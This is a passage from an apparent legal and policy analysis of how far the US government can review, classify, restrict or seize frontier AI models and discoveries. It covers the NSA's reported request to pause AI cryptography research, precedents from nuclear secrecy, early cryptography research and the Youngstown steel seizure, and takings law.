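The most direct proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in the House on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to provide information on training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological risks. Developers could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

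Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put a civilian agency in charge because its work "can be seen and questioned". Her objection applies to both Gottheimer's bill and Trump's framework. The NSA may be the best judge of a hacking model, but it is also one of the agencies most likely to want to use one.

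In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic wrote a bill and circulated it privately in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill provides for regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. Only Commerce could then try to stop the model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

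| Scheme | Who can block a release | On what proof |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Nobody | None; it required reports only |
| Trump's June 2026 order | Nobody, formally | None; the lab may ignore the review |
| The June export letter | The Commerce Secretary, for foreign users | His own judgement that the model might reach foreign military intelligence |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | Its own review of cyber and weapons risks |
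| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model |

Anthropic's test would be hard to meet before release, when the evidence consists of benchmark scores and nobody has been hurt. Baker Botts notes that no incident the labs have disclosed came close to such damage. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which would keep the Pentagon and the NSA out of the decision. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these terms, having recently lost its two best products to a private letter, but requiring officials to show evidence to a judge is reasonable whoever proposes it. The weakness is that a judge who needed weeks to understand a dangerous model would decide too late, unless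 the law also provided for a short emergency pause.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for rules on frontier models, with the outcome uncertain while a Republican holds the White House. Any bill still pending in January will lapse.

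### Testing is not operational use

Testing a model and using it in operations need different permissions from the lab, but they can involve the same copy.

Government testers often get less restricted models than paying customers do. CAISI says that developers frequently supply models with "reduced or removed safeguards", that officials from across government may take part in testing and that some testing happens in classified environments. Government systems may therefore already host less restricted models for a few weeks at a time.

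If a lab gives the government a model for testing, their agreement is the main barrier to the government using it for anything else. The June order says that access must be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, use and nondisclosure, so the secret framework should contain limits on use. How strict they are is unknown, and the order itself gives labs no grounds to sue. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements with CAISI are memoranda of understanding, which courts often treat as statements of intent. A lab that could prove a binding promise would probably get money, but long after the operation that used its model was over.

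Statutes add little protection against an agency's internal use of a company's information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's secrets without authority, and section 705 protects information in a similar way, but both are aimed at disclosure.

Where the model runs may matter more than either, because a lab can watch for misuse and cut off access only on its own servers. On other servers, access logs would record misuse, but they protect the lab only if someone outside the agency reads them.

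An agency would usually have little reason to misuse a test copy, since it can buy most models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, tells the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", the Congressional Research Service reports. The temptation would be greatest with a model that no one can buy yet, or one from a lab that refuses the agency's terms. There is no public evidence that any agency has misused a test copy.

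Tests of hacking ability blur the line between testing a model and using it, even when everyone follows the rules. A model that succeeds on realistic software may find a previously unknown flaw and write code to exploit it. The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so such a result is immediately useful to it. The June order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws but does not require testers to report their discoveries to it.

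## Can the government make a privately built model or discovery secret?

The government usually cannot make a privately built model or discovery secret unless the lab agrees. Ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it. Two statutes cover purely private work, but one concerns nuclear technology and the other applies only when someone seeks a patent. A general-purpose model trained with a lab's own money normally falls outside all of these rules, and so does a weakness that the model finds in the mathematics of encryption. In late 2026 the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research into such weaknesses, though it had no clear power to order them to.

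### What ordinary classification covers

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the rules for most government secrets. An official with the authority to classify must decide that disclosure could damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The information must fall under a listed subject, such as weapons systems, cryptology, or science and technology relating to national security. It must also be owned or controlled by the government, or have been produced by or for it.

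A model that can break into computer networks could meet every condition except the last, because the lab made the weights for itself and owns them. The order defines control as the power of the agency where the information originated to regulate access to it, so an agency can't meet the last condition by announcing that it controls a model that originated in a lab.

A President could widen the definition without Congress, but that alone would achieve little because most lab employees have never signed a secrecy agreement with the government.

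A particular version of a model, or a record of its use, can still come under the order:

| Item | Can officials classify it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with private money and data | No | The lab made it for itself |
| The same weights on a classified network | Not for that reason alone | Copying does not change what the weights reveal, though security rules may stop that copy from leaving |
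| Analysts' requests and the model's answers | Yes, if they contain secrets | They hold government information |
| A version trained further on secret reports | Yes | The weights may reproduce the reports |
| A version that a lab builds under a classified contract | Yes, as far as the contract's security terms say | The lab produces it for the government |
| The government's own tests of a lab's model | Yes | Officials produced the results |

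A model version made for intelligence agencies is not necessarily secret. Claude Gov, for example, differs from the public Claude partly because Anthropic tuned it to accept documents with classified markings and to handle more languages, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. Neither change requires secret training data. Once a lab trains a model on secret reports, however, nobody can identify which weights hold the secrets, so an agency would have to protect all of them. A careful lab would use the classified data to train only a copy of its commercial model.

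A lab with a security clearance has less freedom than a professor without one. The federal security manual for contractors covers information that a cleared company develops outside any classified contract. If the government has already classified the same information, the company must protect it too. If the company suspects that its work needs classifying, it should protect the work and ask the interested agency whether it does. Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, so an NSA official might argue that the agency already knew about a weakness Claude found and was keeping it secret. Nothing public suggests that the agency has done this.

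### Nuclear data

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, by contrast, some information is secret without any official first deciding to classify it, so lawyers call it "born secret". This "Restricted Data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of materials such as enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The category applies no matter who produced the data. In 2001 the Energy Department relied on this to classify parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed privately.

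On the department's reading, a lab whose model worked out an unpublished detail of a warhead would have created Restricted Data. Anyone who passed it on with reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States could face ten years in prison. The model's weights are much less clearly Restricted Data. A general model learns from physics textbooks and public papers, and a rule covering everything that could derive a secret from those sources would also cover physicists. The government would have a stronger argument if the model gave out a working design on request.

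The one major court test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out an account of how a hydrogen bomb works from unclassified reading, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The Progressive, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print it. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that Morland's synthesis was Restricted Data even if its parts were public.

In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it could help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might end in nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly limiting the magazine's freedom to publish. In September, days after the hearing on the magazine's appeal, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that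 contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive ran the article in November.

The main precedent for forbidding someone to publish privately assembled secrets is therefore a single preliminary ruling by a trial judge. The injunction also worked poorly in practice, since it held for about six months before another outsider reached the same material.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

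Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent and Trademark Office shows defence agencies any application whose publication might harm national security. If an agency objects, the office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret, even if the government had no part in the invention. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires it. A person who breaks an order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

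About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to the patent office's annual counts, and the total had been rising slowly. Many cover inventions the military paid for.

The Act gives applicants a right to compensation for damage caused by an order and for the government's use of the invention. An applicant first claims from the agency. If they can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest. The applicant then has to prove what the invention would have earned if it hadn't been kept secret.

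The Invention Secrecy Act gives the government little power over a lab's models or discoveries, because it applies to an invention only when someone files a patent application. Labs protect their weights by keeping them secret, and a mathematical weakness in a cipher isn't patentable. The Act would matter more for a new training method or chip design, though a lab that feared a secrecy order could choose not to apply for a patent.

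### The NSA and the academics

Until the 1970s the NSA had little competition in cryptography because few outsiders did original work. Reason's *Before the NSA Honored Historian David Kahn, the FBI Investigated Him* (2026) recounts how the agency tried to stop Kahn from publishing *The Codebreakers* in 1967. Then in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a system that still protects much of the internet.

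In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that presenting such work at its conferences could break arms export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers worried about Hellman's students, who lacked the protection of permanent university posts, so Hellman presented their papers himself that October.

The following April, the patent office issued secrecy orders at the NSA's request. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and another to a group in Seattle that had invented an inexpensive voice scrambler. Both protested publicly, and the government withdrew the two orders within about six months. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that using the arms export rules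 to license private researchers' cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, that it would not fund part of his research, and the NSA also offered to fund that part itself. Adleman objected because he feared the agency could then classify his results. His concern fits the wording of the classification rules, because research that an agency pays for can become information produced for the government.

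Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then sought an arrangement with universities. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that authors send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The NSA ran the scheme and asked for few changes, but it could not force anyone to comply. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper on ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

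### The request to pause

The dispute returned in 2026, this time involving a few large companies instead of academics. That summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, that their models were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

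Anthropic was still publishing in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing was excellent because the world was choosing new standards, and those that survived such attacks would deserve more trust.

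By the autumn, the labs' findings had become more sensitive. In mid-November Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's models on problems that could break cryptography, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that OpenAI limited the work to a "need to know" basis rather than ending it altogether.

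On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cautioned that the story rested on unnamed sources in one outlet, but the Financial Times reported the same request, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*. VandeHei also describes a request to pause and says intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

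By then the NSA had issued its own public warning, telling organisations on 2 December to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that use different mathematics to resist quantum computers. It called the recent discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". Yet in a second statement with two other agencies, it said that AI advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," said Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which cites the Financial Times. The newspaper's sources said that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the common version of RSA.

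In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed the weaknesses, which researchers at each company had found separately while testing unreleased models. They announced no pause, arguing that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", and did not mention the NSA's reported request. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

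*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that AFP took the statement to mean the companies are still running encryption tests. That is probably right, since the companies describe such testing in the present tense and defend it. VandeHei wrote a day later that it was unclear whether all the labs had paused. The companies therefore seem to have voluntarily given the government most of the secrecy it wanted, but perhaps not the halt to research.

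Coordinating with the NSA does not by itself turn a lab's discovery into government information. But if the labs accepted the small team and it worked for the agency under a contract, its findings would become government information, which officials could classify. The labs would then have moved their own research into the category that Adleman had tried to avoid.

### When can the government forbid publication?

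If the government got a court order to stop a lab from publishing its method for attacking a widely used cipher, the order would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. American courts presume such bans unconstitutional, but in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court left room for exceptions, such as a ban on publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

The leading case is *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The six justices in the majority gave different reasons. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a ban only if disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Several justices stressed that Congress had passed no law authorising such a ban. Judge Warren thought the hydrogen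 bomb article was different on both points, because the danger was far greater and the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed injunctions.

No comparable statute covers private research into breaking codes. The nearest is section 798 of the federal criminal code, which punishes disclosure of classified information about American codes. It defines classified information as whatever an agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution, without saying who must have produced it. An NSA lawyer could argue that the section covers the lab's findings because the government relies on the weakened systems and the agency has designated the findings. But no reported case has applied the section to a person's own discovery, and a ban on disclosure gives the government no power to stop the research itself.

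The government would also struggle to show immediate damage in court after its own agencies had said that the threat was not immediate. The answer would change if a lab had a fast, working attack on RSA-2048 while banks still depended on that encryption. Publishing the attack could do damage within days, which might satisfy even Stewart's test.

The government has a much easier case against people who have promised to keep quiet. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review, although the government conceded that his book contained no classified information. Lab employees with clearances sign similar agreements. The agreements cover what they learned through government work, so a lab would want records showing that it made a discovery independently.

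These arguments are stronger for publication than for research. Asking a model to attack a cipher looks more like conduct than speech, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects experiments. Congress might therefore have more room to restrict the labs' research than to ban a paper. Model weights are even harder to defend as speech, as the encryption export cases showed. But labs already keep their best weights secret, so a secrecy law would mainly affect which customers they could serve.

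### What secrecy does for access

A classified model can run only in approved facilities, for people with clearances and a need to use it. Classification can strengthen the government's position by making it the only possible customer. If the government demands that the lab drop its usage limits, the lab can no longer sell the model to someone else instead. Officials can also decide which of the lab's employees may work on the model by granting or withdrawing clearances. The government would still need a contract or some other power to make the lab build the next version.

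If the government made a model secret, the lab would lose its ordinary customers for it and the use of many of its staff. Foreign nationals cannot normally get clearances, and the June export order showed how much disruption a ban on foreign employees can cause. Commercial sales pay for most of the training of new models, so making a leading model secret would require the government to replace far more money than it has spent on any one lab so far. After the export order, CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026) urged labs to move abroad. Moving would be difficult because the Commerce Department could demand a licence before the weights left the country.

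The government's own users can suffer too. In June the NSA's red teams lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it had come through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, according to an unnamed official cited by Defense One (2026). Secret work also tends to fall behind. Many agencies preferred to build their own software around the labs' chatbots, which often left them far behind the latest public models, according to the Hindustan Times article.

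Secrecy might also discourage labs from telling the government what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic say they reported the weaknesses promptly and voluntarily. A lab that expected a gag order would have reason to report later or to stop looking. The government would then learn less about dangerous capabilities, including those that might help its own spies.

Secrecy can also cover the government's own decisions about models. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", but names no model and cites no legal authority. If the report is accurate, the voluntary testing scheme already gives officials something close to a veto.

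Keeping a discovery secret mostly gains time. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the system that became RSA. The MIT researchers reinvented it within four years, though GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997. AI may shorten that interval, since two labs separately found weaknesses within months of each other.

A few months would still help defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, aims to finish in the same year. But new encryption cannot protect messages already intercepted, and the NSA warns that adversaries are storing them to read later. The NSA also collects foreign messages, so a secret way of reading them would be valuable to it, especially while other countries kept using the old systems. Its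 public advice to abandon those systems works against that interest, which is some evidence that it put protecting American communications first.

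## Can the government take the model itself?

The government probably cannot take a model in peacetime unless Congress passes a new law. Congress ended the general power to requisition property in 1953, and it wrote the remaining seizure laws for factories, mines and telephone lines. The government would also have to pay for what it took. Investors now value a leading lab at around $2 trillion, but a court might price a copy of one model's weights at a small fraction of that.

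### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared that arms production would stop. A few hours before the strike, he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress twice, and Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

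Truman relied on no particular statute. His lawyers argued that a President has inherent power to avert a national catastrophe. On 2 June the Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black reasoned in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (reproduced by FindLaw) that the power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and he found it in neither. Two statutes did allow some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act (DPA), "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

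Judges now rely less on Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence. Jackson argued that a President's power depends on what Congress has done about the same subject, and described three situations.

| What Congress has done | The President's power | How it might apply to a lab's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the act | At its greatest | The President meets every condition of a seizure law that covers weights |
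| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | The government argues that Congress has never considered weights |
| Opposed the act, openly or by implication | "At its lowest ebb" | The lab argues that Congress let the requisition power end and put conditions on the rest |

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already provided other ways to get supplies or settle strikes, and Truman had ignored them. An order to seize model weights without statutory authority would probably belong there too. The government could fairly answer that letting a power expire is not the same as forbidding it, and that Congress could not have considered AI models in 1953. But the surviving seizure laws require a war, a refused order or some other trigger, and a President who skipped those steps because they were slow would be making the same mistake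 as Truman.

A war would help less than a President might expect. Jackson would have given Presidents wide latitude to command troops abroad, but he rejected the idea that a President could gain control over domestic industry by sending them there. That reasoning would apply to a President who cited the 2026 war with Iran as grounds for taking a model. He also dismissed the government's best precedent, Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of a California aircraft plant in June 1941, which Jackson had defended as Attorney General.

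The steel companies got their mills back undamaged after eight weeks. A lab could not restore the secrecy of its weights so easily, because officials could copy them quickly and a judge would struggle to confirm that the officials had deleted every copy. A lab would therefore need an injunction before the copying began. The government told the Court in 1952 that the steel companies did not need an injunction, since they could claim money later. Black pointed out that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover money for a seizure that officials had no authority to make. That doubt would strengthen a lab's request for an injunction.

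### The laws that still allow seizure

Four laws in force, and one that has expired, let a President take over private industrial property.

| Law | Trigger | What the President may take |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, section 18 (50 U.S.C. 3816) | A company refuses or fails to fill an order for the armed forces | Any "plant, mine, or other facility" of that company |
| Industrial mobilisation law (10 U.S.C. 4882) | War, or imminent war, and a refused order | A plant that makes, or could readily make, arms or "necessary supplies" for the forces |
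| War material law of 1917 (50 U.S.C. 82) | War | Any factory, with or without a refused order |
| Communications Act, section 706 (47 U.S.C. 606) | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Use or control of facilities for wire communication |
| DPA Title II (expired 1953) | Three findings about need | Equipment, supplies, materials and facilities, or their use |

Section 18, which the U.S. Code lists under the heading *Utilization of industry*, is the one most useful in peacetime. The government first orders "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy work. If the company refuses, or won't supply the kind or quality ordered, the President may take its plant and run it. A company counts as capable of filling an order if its plant "can be readily converted" to the work. The DPA has no such wording, so section 18 better supports a demand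 that a lab retrain its model. A wilful refusal can also bring up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA.

Before placing an order above $25 million, officials must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days of congressional session. The law also lets either house veto the order in that time, but the Supreme Court held one-house vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the labs had ceilings of $200 million each, so an order of that size could not come as a surprise. Officials might try to stay under the limit by setting a low price, but the lab would dispute it.

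The industrial mobilisation law, section 4882 of title 10 (section 2538 until a 2021 act renumbered it), lets the President act "in time of war or when war is imminent". Congress last declared war in 1942. In *United States v. Averette* (1970), the highest military court read "time of war" in another statute to require a declaration, though other courts have been more flexible. The word "imminent" gives a President more room, because he could argue that fighting already under way made a full war likely.

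Once a war exists, the 1917 law in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* allows the President to requisition a factory even if its owner has not refused anything and has no government contract. A 1991 executive order delegated the President's power to place compulsory orders but not the power to take property, so Hegseth could not sign a seizure order under these laws on his own authority.

Under the *Telecommunications* title of the U.S. Code, the President may close or take control of wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. This power could let officials control the connections through which customers reach a model, but it does not mention taking information stored at the other end of those connections. A separate power, which requires only a national emergency, lets the President close or take over radio stations and transmitting devices that could serve as navigational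 aids. It does not cover a server running Claude.

### Is a lab a plant, and are weights a product?

A data centre fits the word "facility", and the 1917 law defines a factory to include a building used for "any process". Ownership is a harder problem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes that Anthropic relies more on rented cloud capacity, while OpenAI more often buys its own chips and servers. Section 18 allows the seizure of a facility "of such person", meaning the company that refused the order. If Claude's weights sit in a building that Amazon owns and runs, the building's owner has not refused an order, so Section 18 might work better against OpenAI. The 1917 law expressly covers companies that lease a factory, so in a war a lab could not rely on the difference between renting and owning.

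It is less clear that weights are "articles or materials". In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a tariff law meant physical things, which excluded digital models of patients' teeth sent over the internet. The judges were interpreting a different statute, but a lab would cite their reasoning. It would also argue that Congress extended the DPA to services but never did the same for section 18. The mobilisation law uses the word "products", which suits software better.

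Even if the government won the argument over both words, it would gain possession of a plant without owning the model. Section 18 and the mobilisation law provide for rent, which implies that the owner gets the plant back. Officials could plausibly run the model on the seized servers to fill their order. Keeping a copy of the weights after returning the building is much harder to describe as operating a plant and looks more like a permanent taking, which neither law authorises.

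The DPA's expired requisition title would have suited a model better. The U.S. Congress's *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) let the President requisition supplies and materials "or the use thereof" if he found that the defence need was immediate, that no other source would do and that he had exhausted every other way of getting the property on fair terms. Those findings would have been hard to make about Claude in February 2026, when OpenAI was ready to sell. The title ended in 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*, but Congress could restore it in any bill that renews the act.

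### What the government would owe

Eminent domain is a government's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" in return. It does not specify when a President may take property, so he needs a statute that authorizes the taking, and the general federal condemnation laws mainly concern land.

Labs keep their weights as trade secrets, and the Supreme Court has held that a trade secret can be property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned research data that a pesticide maker had given the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency could use the data when considering rivals' applications to sell pesticides and could disclose it to the public. For data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, the Court held that such use or disclosure could be a taking. It found no taking for data submitted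 later, because by then Monsanto knew how the agency could use and disclose it.

Under that second holding, Congress might be able to avoid paying compensation by requiring anyone who sells a frontier model to deposit the weights with the government. The government would then argue that labs had accepted this condition by choosing to sell. A lab would answer with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the government demanded part of farmers' raisin crops. The Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for property, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. The outcome for a lab might depend on whether judges saw permission to sell a frontier model as a special benefit, as with pesticides, or as ordinary commerce, as with raisins.

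Courts normally measure compensation by fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when the taking occurs. They consider the owner's loss, not the government's gain, and disregard any fall in price that the taking itself caused. If a lab's shares fell after officials threatened it, and the government then seized the lab, the two sides would argue over whether the threat was part of the taking.

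Compensation is hard to calculate when the government takes over a business temporarily. After the Army took over an Omaha laundry in the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as for the building. When the government ran the railways from 1917 to 1920, it paid rent based on their average earnings over three earlier years. That formula would work poorly for Anthropic, which made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and whose value lies almost entirely in what investors expect it to earn later.

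Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, a patent owner can't stop the government or its contractor from using the invention without permission, and may only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". The Pentagon could use a lab's patented training method, and if the lab sued, a judge would set the compensation. But the section doesn't cover trade secrets, and a patent describes a method without disclosing any weights.

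### The price of a lab and the price of a copy

On 19 November, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list its shares. At the offer price of $83 a share, it was worth $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar rights, or $1.1 trillion without them (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). When trading closed that day, it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion (Marketplace, *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever*, 2026). On 1 December the shares traded above $110, which implies a value of about $2 trillion, counting options and similar rights.

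The $30.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for the DPA in its 2027 budget would buy about 1.5% of Anthropic at its current valuation. That money is also meant for other purposes, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service. A government that took the whole company would also take on its bills, including more than $600 billion in spending commitments over a decade, many of which it could not cancel.

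Lack of a budget would not necessarily stop a taking, though, because the Treasury pays most court judgments against the United States from a permanent fund that requires no new vote by Congress. A President with statutory authority could seize property first and leave the cost to a later administration.

If the government took only a copy of the weights, the lab would keep the original, its staff and its customers, and could go on selling the model. In *Monsanto*, the Court reasoned that the secret data were valuable because they gave the company an advantage over its rivals. A government copy that never reached a rival might leave most of that advantage intact. Government lawyers could even argue that copying takes nothing. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2021 that a state university had not automatically taken a photographer's property by publishing his picture without permission, since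 he could still use and license it. A lab could distinguish that case because the value of weights, unlike that of a published photograph, depends on keeping them secret.

If a court found a taking, it might base compensation on what the government would have paid for a licence to run the model internally. The nearest evidence is the $200 million ceiling on the 2025 agreements, though those did not hand over weights for unrestricted use. Another measure is the cost of making a replacement. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but that covered serving customers and developing all its models, so one model probably cost much less. These figures suggest a price between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars.

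The lab would ask for far more, arguing that no lab sells unrestricted copies of its best weights at any price, that a leak could destroy the business and that foreign customers might leave. A court would require proof for some of these claims, and the model would be worth less each month as it aged. A government might therefore be more tempted to take a cheap copy of the model than an expensive company, although no existing law clearly lets it take either.

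### Shares, vetoes and government sites

The government can acquire influence over a company without seizing anything. By October 2026 the Trump administration had announced 43 deals, worth around $30 billion, involving shares or rights to buy them, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The largest chip deal gave the government 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion. The Pentagon became the largest shareholder of MP Materials, a rare-earth miner. Analysts quoted in the article say that many of the deals rest on untested legal authority.

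When TIME asked Trump whether the government would also take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $60 billion at its latest target valuation. A person familiar with Anthropic's position told Reuters in July that the company had held no such talks.

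A minority shareholder cannot demand a company's trade secrets or tell it whom to serve. The government's stake in Intel came without a board seat. A director appointed by the government would learn more about a lab's plans and could vote on them, but would also owe duties to the company. At Anthropic, the seven founders together direct a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key matters, and an independent body elects most of the board, so a stake of 5% or 10% would not let the government change the company's usage limits.

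A "golden share" gives its holder a veto over particular decisions, whatever the size of the stake. In 2025 the government got one in U.S. Steel, covering decisions such as moving production abroad, as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. The administration could insist on this because the buyer needed its approval, and no American lab is currently seeking approval for a foreign takeover. A veto over a lab's releases or foreign sales would be like a permanent version of the June export order, but it would not make the lab supply the Pentagon.

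The pending DPA renewal bill, H.R. 7688, would require the government to keep any stake bought with DPA money below 15% and to certify that the company could not raise private equity on reasonable terms (Gillman, *House Defense Production Act Reauthorization Bill Includes Limits on Equity Investments*). No official could honestly certify that about Anthropic, which has just raised $119.5 billion.

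Government-run computing sites could matter more for access than shares. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to run one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The government has also encouraged labs to help pay for shared research computing. The Russian-language article *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) reports that the two labs and the chipmaker AMD will put more than $1 billion into Trump's Genesis Mission, a federal science programme. An associated computing network is meant to reach two gigawatts of capacity by 2030. If a lab places its weights on a government machine, officials already hold a copy when a dispute begins. The licence still limits how they may use it, but the lab could not simply switch the model off and would have to go to court to enforce those limits.

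### Nationalising AI development

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, a public wealth fund would hold voting shares and get equal representation on each company's board. His main aim is to give the public a share of the profits and a say in the companies, not to supply the military.

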